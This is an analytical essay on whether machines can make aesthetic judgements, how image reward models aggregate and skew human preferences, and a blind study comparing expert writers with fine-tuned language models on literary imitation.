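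People do not expect this kind of independence in science. A patient who takes the pills her doctor prescribes needs only a good reason to trust the doctor, because nobody can check everything for themselves. Nguyen says the two cases differ because people mainly want the right answer in science, whereas in appreciation they aim at the right answer but value the search more than the answer.

Nguyen compares this to playing a game. He and his spouse try to win at board games, but neither studies strategy guides alone, because one-sided matches would be dull. They need to aim at winning, but they play for the sake of the contest. Similarly, a viewer who did not care about understanding a picture correctly would stop at the first interpretation that pleased her and miss most of what there was to find. Nguyen likens accepting an expert's verdict to a marathon runner taking a taxi to the finishing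 line.

This account gives little support to the argument against machines. Brandon's verdicts are usable, and the loss is his own. If Ana accepted a model's verdict on the blurred photograph, she might gain a true belief but miss the pleasure of working it out. That loss may also be a reason to keep human evaluators, but it would not show that the model's verdict was mistaken, or even that it was not a judgement. Nguyen does suggest that acquaintance may be part of what makes something an aesthetic judgement, but he leaves the question open.

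In *Art as a Shelter from Science*, Nguyen suggests that people made rules for appreciation to protect an activity they cherish, and that aesthetic properties partly depend on obedience to those rules. A rule against taking aesthetic verdicts from machines might then resemble the rule against using a computer in a chess tournament, which players have good reason to keep even though the computer plays better than they do.

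*Autonomy and aesthetic valuing* objects that Nguyen misconstrues the value of aesthetic belief and that his account conflicts with the restrictions on testimony. The first objection has some force, since someone who discovered that she had badly misread a novel she had loved for twenty years would probably mind, however much she had enjoyed reading it. Adopting a critic's verdict on a film also seems odd even for someone who has finished thinking about it and so would lose no further engagement. Nguyen may therefore have identified only one of the reasons for avoiding deference.

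### Whether present systems feel anything

The second premise is easiest to accept for a score predictor, because a weighted sum of image features gives no reason to think that the system enjoys the picture.

Language models are a harder case, because they can write sentences such as "I find this moving". But they learned from text by people who wrote such sentences, so they could produce them whether or not they felt anything. Their reports of bodily sensation also did not match people's in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*. Neither point proves that they feel nothing, since a machine's feelings, if it had any, might be quite unlike those of a creature with a body.

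Some philosophers think that people dismiss machine feeling too quickly. In *Can machines have emotions?*, Vaidya (2024) rejects a common argument that machines cannot have emotions because they cannot feel. He aims to show that this argument needs critical examination, not to prove that machines can have emotions, though he does argue that machines with artificial general intelligence could. In *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, published in the popular magazine *Philosophy Now*, Sunday Grève and Yu defend a way of answering yes. Neither claim greatly weakens the second premise, which is about present systems. An emotion without any feeling would also not meet Kant's requirement that the pleasure be felt.

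*A neural network account to Kant's philosophical aesthetics* (2024) tries to reconstruct Kant's theory using a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images or sounds and a discriminator learns to tell them from real examples. The paper compares the generator to the faculty Kant calls imagination and the discriminator to the one he calls understanding. The harmony between these faculties corresponds to the generator and discriminator approaching convergence, where training settles down. On this reading of Kant, people feel the harmony as pleasure and then misattribute that pleasure to the object.

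The comparison makes Kant's free play of imagination and understanding less mysterious, but it does not show that a network feels the pleasure Kant attributes to it. A graph of two modules converging would look the same whether or not the network felt anything. The reconstruction also relies on free play, one of the more doubtful parts of Kant's theory.

Another approach is to define pleasure by what it does. Matthen, in *The Pleasure of Art*, describes a kind of pleasure that motivates people to continue the activity that produces it. Someone who enjoys a painting in this way keeps looking at it. If this were enough for pleasure, a programmer could build a crude version by having a program re-examine a picture for as long as it kept finding new patterns. Few people would say that the program enjoyed the picture, so a definition that covered machines would probably need a further condition.

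Hu, in *Machine Neuroaesthetics Is Advancing Computational Creativity*, proposes studying the aesthetic and affective representations inside generative models. This could show whether an internal state tracks beauty and influences what a model does next, which would be better evidence than the model's own statements. But a network can represent that a photograph shows a grieving man without feeling grief, and it might represent pleasure without feeling it.

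It seems safe to say that score predictors lack feeling. Language models probably lack it too, but no agreed test for feeling in a machine could settle the matter. So even if aesthetic judgement requires feeling, we can conclude only that language models probably don't make aesthetic judgements.

### Critics who feel no pleasure

A critic who always agrees with the best judges but feels nothing is a good test of the first premise. *The Algorithmic Eye*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that language models like GPT-5 may be the closest thing yet to David Hume's "true critics". In 1757, Hume looked for a standard of taste in the verdicts of people with wide experience, fine discrimination and freedom from prejudice. According to the essay, models qualify without needing to feel anything, because they have access to more examples, have fewer personal prejudices and can compare works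 instantly.

*The Implicit Economics of Valuing AI-Generated Text* (2026) similarly describes training on the preferences of thousands of human raters as one way to aggregate the judgements of many true judges. But this assumes the raters are experts. A company that recruited whoever was available would get a different result.

Both proposals leave out part of Hume's view. He thought pleasure in beauty was a matter of sentiment, which people can train. Practice and freedom from prejudice improve a critic's responses, but they cannot help a critic who has none. A machine without such responses could at most follow a standard set by people's feelings.

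Suppose a program evaluates new string quartets and its verdicts always match those of the best judges. If the program has beliefs, Meskin could say that it makes aesthetic judgements. Kant and Gorodeisky would deny this, and the program's past verdicts could not settle the disagreement. Now suppose half of the best judges find a new quartet profound and the other half find it empty. Each judge can listen again and check whether the feeling remains. The program can process the recording again, but if its only measure of success is agreement with the judges, there is no correct answer for it to find until they agree. A better program might persuade one side by pointing out a theme they had missed, but only if those judges could hear the theme and responded to it.

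Suppose that Ruth, a critic who has reviewed concerts for thirty years, loses all pleasure in music after an illness. She can still hear that a slow movement drags or that the cellist is rushing, and her readers notice no change. On a strict version of Kant's view, her reviews no longer contain judgements of taste, which is hard to believe. The looser version can still count her verdicts as judgements of taste, because they draw on thirty years of pleasure.

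Ruth's colleague Paul has never enjoyed music. He learned from his teachers what good judges admire, and his reviews are as accurate as hers. He is much more like the program than she is. If his verdicts count as judgements, then a lack of feeling does not disqualify the program's verdicts, although the program might still fail to judge because it believes nothing. If his verdicts do not count, the difference between him and Ruth is that she used to feel pleasure in music, since neither of them feels any now.

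It seems that both critics can judge a quartet but neither can now fully appreciate it. Gorodeisky gives a milder example, in which her cousin Melissa, after months of listening to Miles Davis's *Birth of the Cool*, believes that it is an excellent album but confesses that she does not enjoy it. Gorodeisky thinks that Melissa has failed to acknowledge the album's value fully. That may be so, but Melissa's belief about the album is still correct. The example supports the first premise better as a claim about appreciation than as a claim about verdicts.

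Ruth's loss could still affect her work eventually. If she had relied on pleasure to notice when something unfamiliar succeeded, she might misjudge a new style that resembled nothing she had ever enjoyed. A predictor trained only on old ratings could make the same mistake, and developers would then need new ratings from people who could respond to the style.

### How far to rely on an unfeeling system

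If the argument succeeds, a system that labels a photograph "beautiful" has not made an aesthetic judgement. Its output is closer to an instrument reading, which can still be good evidence. A smoke alarm can't smell smoke, but its sounding is a good reason to leave the building. If a program had Fechter's record of recognising musical talent, Miss Beevor would have much the same reason to believe it as to believe him.

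Ana might have less reason to replace a judgement of her own. Robson and Sinclair discuss a puzzle that goes back to Kant. It seems wrong to reverse an aesthetic judgement merely because other people disagree, yet their disagreement does seem to be a reason for doubt. In practice, the person can go back to the work, like the listener in Nguyen's *The Uses of Aesthetic Testimony* (2017) who gives a disliked album another hearing because of what others say about it. A high score from a reliable system could prompt Ana to look again at a photograph she had dismissed. It would help more if the system also pointed out the figure in the blur, since she could then check for herself.

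Even if the argument failed, no system would become more reliable as a result. A machine that really enjoyed photographs might have poor taste, so developers would still have to compare its judgements with those of people whose taste they had some reason to trust.

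## One standard of beauty or many

Even people with excellent taste disagree, so developers who rely on their judgments have to decide how to handle the disagreement. A reward model has to combine all the conflicting judgments into a single score.

### How a majority becomes a rule

Suppose 100 people compare two pictures of a harbour, and 60 prefer the polished one while 40 prefer the rough one. The Bradley-Terry formula, which relates differences in score to choices, then implies the gap

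r(polished) - r(rough) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The score gap of 0.41 still reflects the minority's preference, since putting it back into the formula gives 60% again. But a generator that always picks the higher score makes only polished pictures, whether the gap is 0.01 or 4.

Keeping only the highest-scoring picture from each batch has nearly the same effect. If a generator makes polished and rough pictures of harbours equally often, and a company keeps the best of every ten, a rough one is kept only when all ten are rough, which happens about once in 1,024 batches.

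Developers who train a generator on the score usually also penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard set-up, the best possible result is

odds after training = odds before training × exp(gap/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Starting from even odds, a β of 1 gives 60% polished pictures, the same as the raters' split. A β of 0.1 gives odds of about 58 to 1, or 98% polished. Training on a majority's preferences therefore doesn't have to exaggerate them, but it will if developers push hard for higher scores.

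The majority can also grow before training starts. Developers often discard comparisons on which raters disagreed, because disagreement can be a sign of carelessness. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, note that the training pairs for HPSv3, a widely used reward model for images, were filtered for agreement. Suppose five randomly chosen raters see each pair of harbours, and the developers keep a pair only if at least four of the five agree. With a 60/40 split, four or more will choose the polished picture 34% of the time and the rough one 9% of the time. Without any change in taste, the polished picture then wins 79% of the remaining pairs, and the gap in scores rises from 0.41 to 1.35.

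### Blur as a fault and as a virtue

Some of the 40 people who chose the rough harbour may share the others' taste but have a different idea of what kind of picture they are looking at. In "Categories of Art" (1970), the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that the aesthetic qualities a work seems to have depend on the category in which a person perceives it. A feature is *standard* for a category if it helps to make a work a member of it, as flatness does for paintings. *Variable* features, such as a painting's colours, make no difference to membership. A *contra-standard* feature, such as an object sticking out of the canvas, tends to disqualify a work.

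In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), Walton imagined a society that has no painting but makes works called guernicas. These all share the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but their surfaces are moulded in relief, some jagged and some gently rolling. To these people, Picasso's canvas would be a completely flat guernica. Viewers used to paintings find it violent and dynamic, but Walton thought the other society would find it "cold, stark, lifeless", or restful, or perhaps just dull. They would notice its flatness and ignore the colour patches, which are the same in every guernica.

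Blur works the same way. Sharpness is standard for a passport photograph, so a blurred one is a bad example of its kind. In a panning shot, where the photographer swings the camera to follow a cyclist, a streaked background is standard and gives an impression of speed. If the background were sharp, the cyclist might seem to be standing still. Ana may have given the street photograph a 2 because she took it for a failed attempt at a sharp one.

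Walton held that only some categories are correct for a work. The evidence for a category includes what the artist intended, whether the category was established in the artist's society, and whether the work is better when people see it in that category. *Aesthetic Properties* later restates parts of the theory in reply to critics, but the example of blur needs only the basic idea. A person who dismisses a blurred panning shot as a failed passport picture is mistaken, whatever her taste.

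A predictor that receives only pixels has to infer the category from them. It often can, since a streaked road behind a sharp cyclist is a strong clue. But Walton's argument implies that two objects could look the same and still belong to different categories, in which case the pixels would not be enough. A reward model usually also receives the prompt, in which the user may explicitly ask for blur.

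### Whose ratings trained the LAION predictor

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which takes only a picture as input, has had a large influence on image generation. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its Stable Diffusion generator on pictures selected using the predictor. It is hard to tell whether newer generators depend on it, because companies have become more secretive about their training data.

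Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced its ratings to three collections:

| Collection | Pictures | Raters | Mean ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of DPChallenge, an English-language photography contest site | 210.1 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
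| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.48 |

For most pictures in the two smaller collections, the "average" rating is one person's opinion. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings in the second collection. According to a warning in its documentation, they were mostly Western and their taste leaned towards fantasy and the "nerdy". Christoph Schuhmann, the German schoolteacher who founded LAION, weighted the collections according to what he called his "subjective taste". He also encouraged others to improve on the predictor.

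The photography predictor learned only from average ratings, which left out important information about each contest's theme and how much the voters disagreed. DPChallenge members had voted on photographs within a contest on a theme, such as skyscapes, so a 6 in one contest did not mean the same as a 6 in another. The theme was the nearest thing in the data to one of Walton's categories. The researchers who assembled AVA also kept the full spread of votes for each photograph, and found that photographs that divided the voters tended to be unconventional.

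Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common cut-off for high quality in computer vision research. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but no African, Egyptian or Islamic works. This is unlikely to be chance, because at the museum-wide rate, about nine of the 13,054 Islamic works and nine of the 13,269 Egyptian works would have reached 6.5.

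The researchers call this an "imperial gaze", in which Western taste sets the standard for everyone's art. But no Greek, Roman or medieval work reached 6.5 either, and the Greek and Roman department had the lowest median score in the museum, 4.29, compared with 4.56 for Islamic art. These departments hold many pots, statues and other three-dimensional objects. Taylor and colleagues accept that the predictor's higher scores for flat, figurative art may account for part of the gap. Comparing Persian miniatures with European paintings would separate the two explanations better than comparing whole departments.

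Differences between flat pictures were also large. The researchers scored 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. Works by Edouard Cortès, who painted French street scenes, had a median score of 7.09, while Pablo Picasso's had a median of 5.51. Somebody might prefer Cortès, so the medians alone do not show that the predictor is wrong. The cut-off is more worrying, because a developer who kept only pictures scoring at least 6.5 would keep 208 of the 214 works by Cortès and one of the 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored as high as 6.

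Taylor and colleagues recommend measures that describe a picture without saying how good it is, rather than a better universal score. They suggest that this predictor actually measures photorealism. That label seems slightly off, since Hokusai's woodblock prints scored well and Impressionist paintings had a higher median score than Realist ones. "Recognisable scenes and people" might fit better. But the general proposal is sensible, because users could ask for more or less of the property and nobody would have to treat a low value as a defect.

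### Asking for an ugly picture

A reward model that receives the prompt may be able to avoid the predictor's mistake. Guo and colleagues tested whether reward models do avoid it when the prompt asks for something most people would call bad. They had a language model, Qwen3-VL, rewrite 300 ordinary captions as what they call "anti-aesthetic" prompts, each requesting a few defects such as poor lighting or missing detail. Generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version. Each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt, and a correct model would give the higher score to the picture that fit that prompt better.

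HPSv3 chose correctly for 38.1% of the pairs, which is worse than chance. CLIP-L, a version of the caption-matching network CLIP that was not trained on people's preferences, chose correctly for 91.3%, so the prompts were not too complicated for a fairly small network. Two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, scored 85.1% and 76.2%, so training on preferences does not inevitably cause this failure.

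Qwen3-VL, the language model that wrote the prompts, also supplied the correct answers. To check them, the researchers had 18 people label a sample of 40, and the two sets of labels agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80. It is also much easier to settle which picture fits a description than which is more beautiful. But the sample was small, and the researchers had removed pictures that might upset people.

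The accuracy figures also imply that the degraded picture was the right answer in the great majority of pairs. A model that scored ugly pictures higher regardless of the prompt would have done well on this test, so CLIP-L's 91.3% may overstate how well it matched pictures to prompts. The imbalance does not account for HPSv3's errors, because HPSv3 usually scored the undegraded picture higher even when the prompt specified the degraded one. In a separate test with edited faces, HPSv3 scored an angry face above a happy one only 19% of the time when the prompt specified anger.

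Deliberate blur lowered HPSv3's score by about 8 points, on a scale where ordinary pictures from Nano Banana, a Google image generator, average about 12. HPSv3 therefore seems to penalize blur even in a kind of picture where it belongs.

Guo and colleagues also had HPSv3 score about 10,000 real paintings, which averaged 5.86. Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* got 1.73, although it was captioned as Fauvist, a style known for unnatural colour. One possible objection is that reward models are meant for generated pictures and are simply unfamiliar with old paintings. The researchers reply that a generator trained on these scores will learn to avoid such styles, whatever the reason for the low scores. This is a good reply about the effects of training, but it does not establish that HPSv3 would score new pictures in those styles equally low.

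### Attractive faces and changing faces

A score meant to measure the quality of a picture can also depend on who is in it. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces. The researchers told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Within each set, they could therefore compare two real photographs, which had no flaws from a generator.

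Participants tended to rank the more attractive of the two real faces higher. This was reasonable for those told to rank by aesthetic preference, but it also happened among those told to rank by "image fidelity/quality". The tendency was weaker in the second group, so the wording of the instructions matters. The researchers assumed that the real photographs were similar in quality. If the more attractive people were also better lit, some of the effect would reflect the quality of the photographs.

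The researchers used these rankings to simulate the kind of leaderboard on which websites rank image generators by visitors' choices. Attractive AI-generated faces beat less attractive real ones by about 124 points, or roughly two wins in every three comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points. A company could therefore climb such a leaderboard by making the people in its pictures better looking.

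Reward models trained on people's choices showed a similar pattern. The researchers edited 40 features of 100 faces one at a time, and attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five preference models tested, including HPSv3. The exception was ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put less emphasis on personal taste. For real photographs of faces, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score was 0.35, so attractiveness accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores.

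Even a modest correlation can matter when software searches for higher scores. Mannering and colleagues gave the image generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which it builds a picture, to raise the score from the reward model HPSv2.1. The predicted attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the reward model was given the prompt for an unattractive face throughout.

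The researchers also tried subtracting the part of the score that attractiveness can predict. For one generator's pictures, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's scores from 0.33 to 0.09. But the correction needs its own measure of attractiveness, which the researchers trained on labels from a collection of celebrity photographs, so it still relies on somebody's taste in faces. It also doesn't correct for biases that nobody has thought to measure.

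Racial bias is one example. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with generated pictures of people of different races in various occupations, paired them with prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor", and adjusted the noise to raise the score. Among people whom a classifier had not labelled White at the start, 89.2% were labelled White at the end when the score came from HPS, an earlier relative of HPSv3, and 76.1% when it came from ImageReward. People labelled White at the start nearly always kept that label.

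CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, also produced a 36.2% shift, so raters are probably not the only source of the bias. The search was also very intensive, and just picking the best of four pictures would produce a smaller effect. But the scores were biased before any search. When Abdel Magid and colleagues compared closely matched pictures of people of different races, HPS and ImageReward gave the highest average ranks to White people, even when the prompt contained a word like "dishonest".

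They also found that raising scores from PickScore made pictures of women more sexualised. The share of pictures that a filter flagged as unsuitable for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. PickScore did best of the preference models on requests for ugly pictures, so doing well on one of these tests does not guarantee doing well on another.

### Value capture and full alignment

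C. Thi Nguyen's "Value Capture" (2024) describes one way a score can do harm. Value capture happens when people or institutions with rich, subtle values adopt a simpler version, usually a number, that their surroundings offer them. For instance, a woman buys a step counter to be healthy and ends up caring about her step count even when her knees hurt.

Something similar could happen to a company that wants its generator to make good pictures and uses HPSv3 to measure its progress. Guo and colleagues prompted several generators for an anti-war picture showing the horror of war. DanceFlux, a version of the Flux generator with extra training on an aesthetic score, produced a clean image with an inappropriately warm feeling, which scored 15.0 on HPSv3. Nano Banana's picture kept the horror and scored 11.9. A team that had come to care about the score for its own sake would consider DanceFlux's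 picture better. Nguyen's idea applies to the team and not to the generator, because the generator had no richer values to lose.

In a 2024 paper on AI alignment, Helliwell argues against *full* aesthetic alignment. Art history gives this conclusion some support. Many people once found Fauvism, Expressionism and abstract painting ugly, and a system that perfectly matched the taste of 1904 would have steered painters away from all three. However, most pictures that people find ugly never become admired, so a low score does not indicate hidden merit. This history is a reason to leave room for work that departs from current taste without rewarding every departure.

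### Majority defaults and unusual requests

A default that follows the majority is easier to defend than these criticisms may suggest. Someone who types "a harbour at dawn" has not said whether the picture should be polished or rough. If the generator knows nothing else about the user, a polished picture will suit 60 people in 100. A generator that tried to be fair by making 60% of its pictures polished and 40% rough would suit fewer of them:

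0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

When a user's wishes are unknown, guessing with the majority is the best policy for a single picture. Guo and colleagues accept that there is an average preference, as a statistical fact. They object mainly to generators that impose it on users who have asked for something else. The case for guessing doesn't apply there, because these users have said what they want.

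The defence is also weaker for a generator that offers four pictures at once. Four polished harbours still suit only 60 of the 100 people, but two polished and two rough ones give everyone something they like. A reward model that scores each picture separately cannot reward this kind of variety, because polished harbours will get the four highest scores.

Some generators already follow unusual requests. Guo and colleagues tested how often a generator's picture from the anti-aesthetic prompt fitted that prompt better than its ordinary picture did. This happened 99% of the time for Nano Banana, 78% for Flux Krea, 56% for Flux Dev and 36% for DanceFlux. The test is lenient, since a slightly blurred picture would pass even if the user had asked for a very blurred one. But it does show that a commercial generator can make attractive pictures by default and still respond when someone wants the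 opposite. Google has not disclosed enough about Nano Banana's training for outsiders to explain its result.

Flux Krea is a more surprising case, because its developers did train it on aesthetic preferences. They used their own team's taste because they had concluded that an average of everyone's preferences satisfies nobody. They also started from a rawer version of the Flux generator, and Guo and colleagues suggest that either choice might explain the result. If the choice of taste explains it, a narrower standard left users more freedom than a universal one. But a user who disliked the Krea team's taste would still need another generator.

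Newer generators can also make an unattractive face when a user wants one. Mannering and colleagues compared one such face from GPT-Image-2, which OpenAI released in 2026, with an attractive but visibly flawed face from a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion. All four preference models they applied gave the older picture the higher score. A developer who trusted those scores would have a reason to train the newer generator to ignore requests for unattractive faces.

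## Literary quality and the gap between expert and general readers

To judge whether a model writes well, we must first decide whose opinion counts. Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* makes the classic case for relying on a few good readers. Hume started from two beliefs that seem to conflict. The first is that beauty exists only in the mind of the person contemplating a thing, so nobody's feeling about a poem can be false. The second is that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton seems as absurd as thinking a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

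### Hume's true judges

Hume thought human minds were similar enough for certain qualities to please nearly everyone who notices them. Many readers don't notice them, just as a man with a fever cannot judge flavours. He therefore took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of "true judges", who combine good sense and a delicate taste with practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

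Hume explained delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. Bystanders laugh at both until the barrel is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

A common objection to Hume's account is that it is circular. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) gives the philosopher Peter Kivy's version of the charge. Good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with Hume's five qualities, and critics show that they have these qualities by approving good works. If so, nobody could identify the good critics without already knowing which works were good.

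Kivy thought he could break most of the circle, because one can check whether a critic is prejudiced or muddled without knowing which books are good. Delicacy is harder to check. Kivy suggested that people who generally feel strong emotions are likely to have it, but Windsor points out that Hume advised such people to cultivate a delicate taste, which suggests Hume did not expect them to have one already.

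Windsor's own reply relies on the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later. Establishing this doesn't require a panel of true judges. Critics can work out rough rules from works that have lasted and use them to test one another. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London arguing about Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's receding hand is too large, and the other admits to having missed it. A visitor who keeps noticing such things gives some evidence of finer taste, even if both agree that the painting is great.

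This test avoids the circularity in Hume's account, but it is very slow. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-17th century until the early 20th. The test also can't assess a paragraph that a language model wrote last week. Windsor also doubts that admiration for the classics is as universal as Hume supposed, and suggests that there may be several "worlds" of taste, each with its own good judges. A good judge of literary fiction might then be a poor judge of romance novels.

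### A blind contest between writers and models

Researchers who can't wait to see which works last usually choose judges by their credentials. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 expert readers from leading American programmes that award the MFA, the highest degree in creative writing. They also recruited 516 general readers, all college graduates from the United States or Britain, through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research.

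The experts first wrote excerpts in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Junot Díaz. For each excerpt, they received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of what the excerpt should contain. They earned $75 per excerpt, which could be up to 450 words long, and had no time limit. Three experts imitated each author, which produced 150 human excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, and the researchers paired each human excerpt with one from a model.

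For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 living authors from the list. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each passage, and trained the model to produce the passage from its summary. They left the passages on which the contest was based out of the training data. They then compared one excerpt from each fine-tuned model with the three human imitations of the same author, making 90 pairs.

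Readers compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written them. In one task they chose the better-written excerpt, and in another, which also showed the author's original, they chose the one closer to the author's style. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair in each task, and no expert judged their own work. There were 10,920 judgements in all.

### Odds ratios and win rates

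Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results mainly as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no preference, a ratio above 1 means a preference for the AI text, and a ratio below 1 means a preference for the human text.

| Readers and question | Prompting alone: odds ratio | AI wins | After fine-tuning: odds ratio | AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
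| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

When the AI text was produced by prompting alone, expert and general readers judged the same 150 pairs and had opposite preferences on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, general readers by a wider margin.

The odds ratios are easy to misread. A ratio of 8.16 sounds as if experts chose the AI text eight times for every time they chose the human one, but the AI text won 74% of the comparisons, which is less than three to one. The reason seems to be that the figure compares two sets of odds. If the AI text wins a share p of comparisons, the odds of choosing it are p/(1 - p), and the odds of choosing the human text are (1 - p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives

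odds ratio = [p/(1 - p)]²

which is the square of the ordinary odds. When p is 0.74, the ordinary odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, and their square is about 8.1. The other win rates that the researchers give for the fine-tuned models fit the same formula.

The same calculation in reverse gives the table's win rates for prompting alone. The square root of 1.82 is about 1.35, and 1.35/2.35 is about 57%. The researchers describe the experts' initial preference for human writing as "six- to eight-fold", but by this calculation it was less than threefold.

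*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper with 131 general readers, reports somewhat larger margins. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the AI was only prompted, and the AI text in 62% after it was fine-tuned. These percentages are based on the majority verdict for each pair, which tends to enlarge a lead. If three voters each had an independent 73% chance of choosing the human text, the majority would choose it about 82% of the time.

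### How far readers agreed

Experts' agreement on quality (kappa) was 0.41 with prompting alone and 0.67 after fine-tuning. For general readers it was 0.08 and 0.12, barely above chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement among general readers because their tastes vary.

Readers can have a clear preference as a group even when their kappa is low, because kappa leaves out agreement due to a shared leaning. If the AI text gets 70% of the votes, two readers would agree 58% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.12 raises that only to about 63%. So general readers leaned towards the AI text, but the particular pair they read made little difference to their choice.

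For the experts, the same calculation gives agreement of about 84%. They seem to have fairly reliably preferred the AI excerpt in some pairs and rejected it in others, so their 58% preference for the AI text doesn't mean they found the two kinds of writing nearly equal.

A reward model trained on general readers' choices would mostly learn the group's overall leaning, because one reader's choice between two particular passages does little to predict another's. In the first round, general readers leaned towards text that experts disliked.

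### Clichés and AI detectors

Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that general readers mostly explained their choices by citing flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and what an image or sentence contributed to the whole.

One pair of excerpts shows what experts might notice. Both imitate the ending of Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, a novel about a woman who tries to sleep for a year. The narrator watches footage of a woman, who looks like her friend Reva, leaping from the World Trade Center. In Gemini's version, she sees the fall as "my own search for meaning in a world that often felt meaningless". In the fine-tuned model's version, she says "I wasn't hurt. I didn't feel sad." Gemini's version explains the theme, while the fine-tuned model's leaves the reader to wonder whether the narrator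 is telling the truth.

The fine-tuned excerpts were also harder for software to identify as AI-written. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither program flagged any human-written excerpts.

When the AI excerpts were produced by prompting alone, experts were less likely to choose those with higher AI-detection scores from Pangram. General readers' choices were much less closely related to the score. The experts may have been responding to real faults that the detector also picks up. But readers who know ChatGPT's habits can recognise its writing without a label, so the experts may also have marked excerpts down for being AI-written, which Hume would have called prejudice.

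The experts' written comments give some support to the first explanation. Two experts separately picked out the same awkward metaphor about uncooked spaghetti, and two picked out a line about a tarot card. Like the wine tasters, they were probably responding to real features of what they were judging.

To measure clichés, Chakrabarty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 list possible ones and kept only those that two of the researchers had each accepted. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram scores and experts' preferences when models were only prompted, and for a statistically insignificant 1.3% after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning changed the experts' preference by removing quirks such as clichés.

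Clichés are probably part of the explanation, but there is little evidence for the rest. Even before fine-tuning, the three stylistic features measured together accounted for only about a quarter of the link. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged only one excerpt in 30, so there may have been too little variation left for clichés to explain. Fine-tuning also taught the model an author's vocabulary and rhythm, which may matter more than removing clichés. For example, experts praised the fine-tuned imitation of Junot Díaz for its wry use of Spanish slang, but had found Gemini's version oddly poetic.

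### Short imitations to order

The contest mainly tested prose style. The summaries specified what should happen in each excerpt, so the task didn't require inventing a situation or deciding what was worth writing about. The researchers reply that it still required choices about words, syntax, voice and framing. It did, but a writer can make those choices well and still have nothing interesting to say.

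The human writers were also working outside their own voices. Creative writing programmes have long told students to find their own voice, whereas fine-tuning on an author's books trains a model to imitate that author. The models trained on everything the author had published, while the humans' instructions contained 20 excerpts. Some of the writers may already have known the authors' work well, but a fairer test would have given them time to study the complete works. A harder test for the AI would have compared its output with stories the same writers wrote in their own voices. The quality comparison also did not include the famous authors' own writing, so it does not show that readers prefer a fine-tuned model's work to Han Kang's.

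The wording of the quality question may have helped the AI as well. It listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as things to consider, and defined fluency as "natural and smooth writing", but did not mention originality or insight. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone judged them.

The experts' preference for the quality of the AI text is the least certain of the four results after fine-tuning. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.16 to 3.02, or from about 52% to 63% of comparisons. The interval accounts for differences between readers, but the study used only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, one per author, and a different 30 might have done better or worse.

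The improvement from fine-tuning is harder to dismiss as chance. The two rounds are hard to compare directly because the second used fewer authors and only one of the three models. But among the 30 authors in both rounds, the AI's share of quality votes rose for 24, and the median change was an increase of 13.4 percentage points. The amount of training text made little difference, although the researchers could use 22 books by Haruki Murakami and only two by Tony Tulathimutte.

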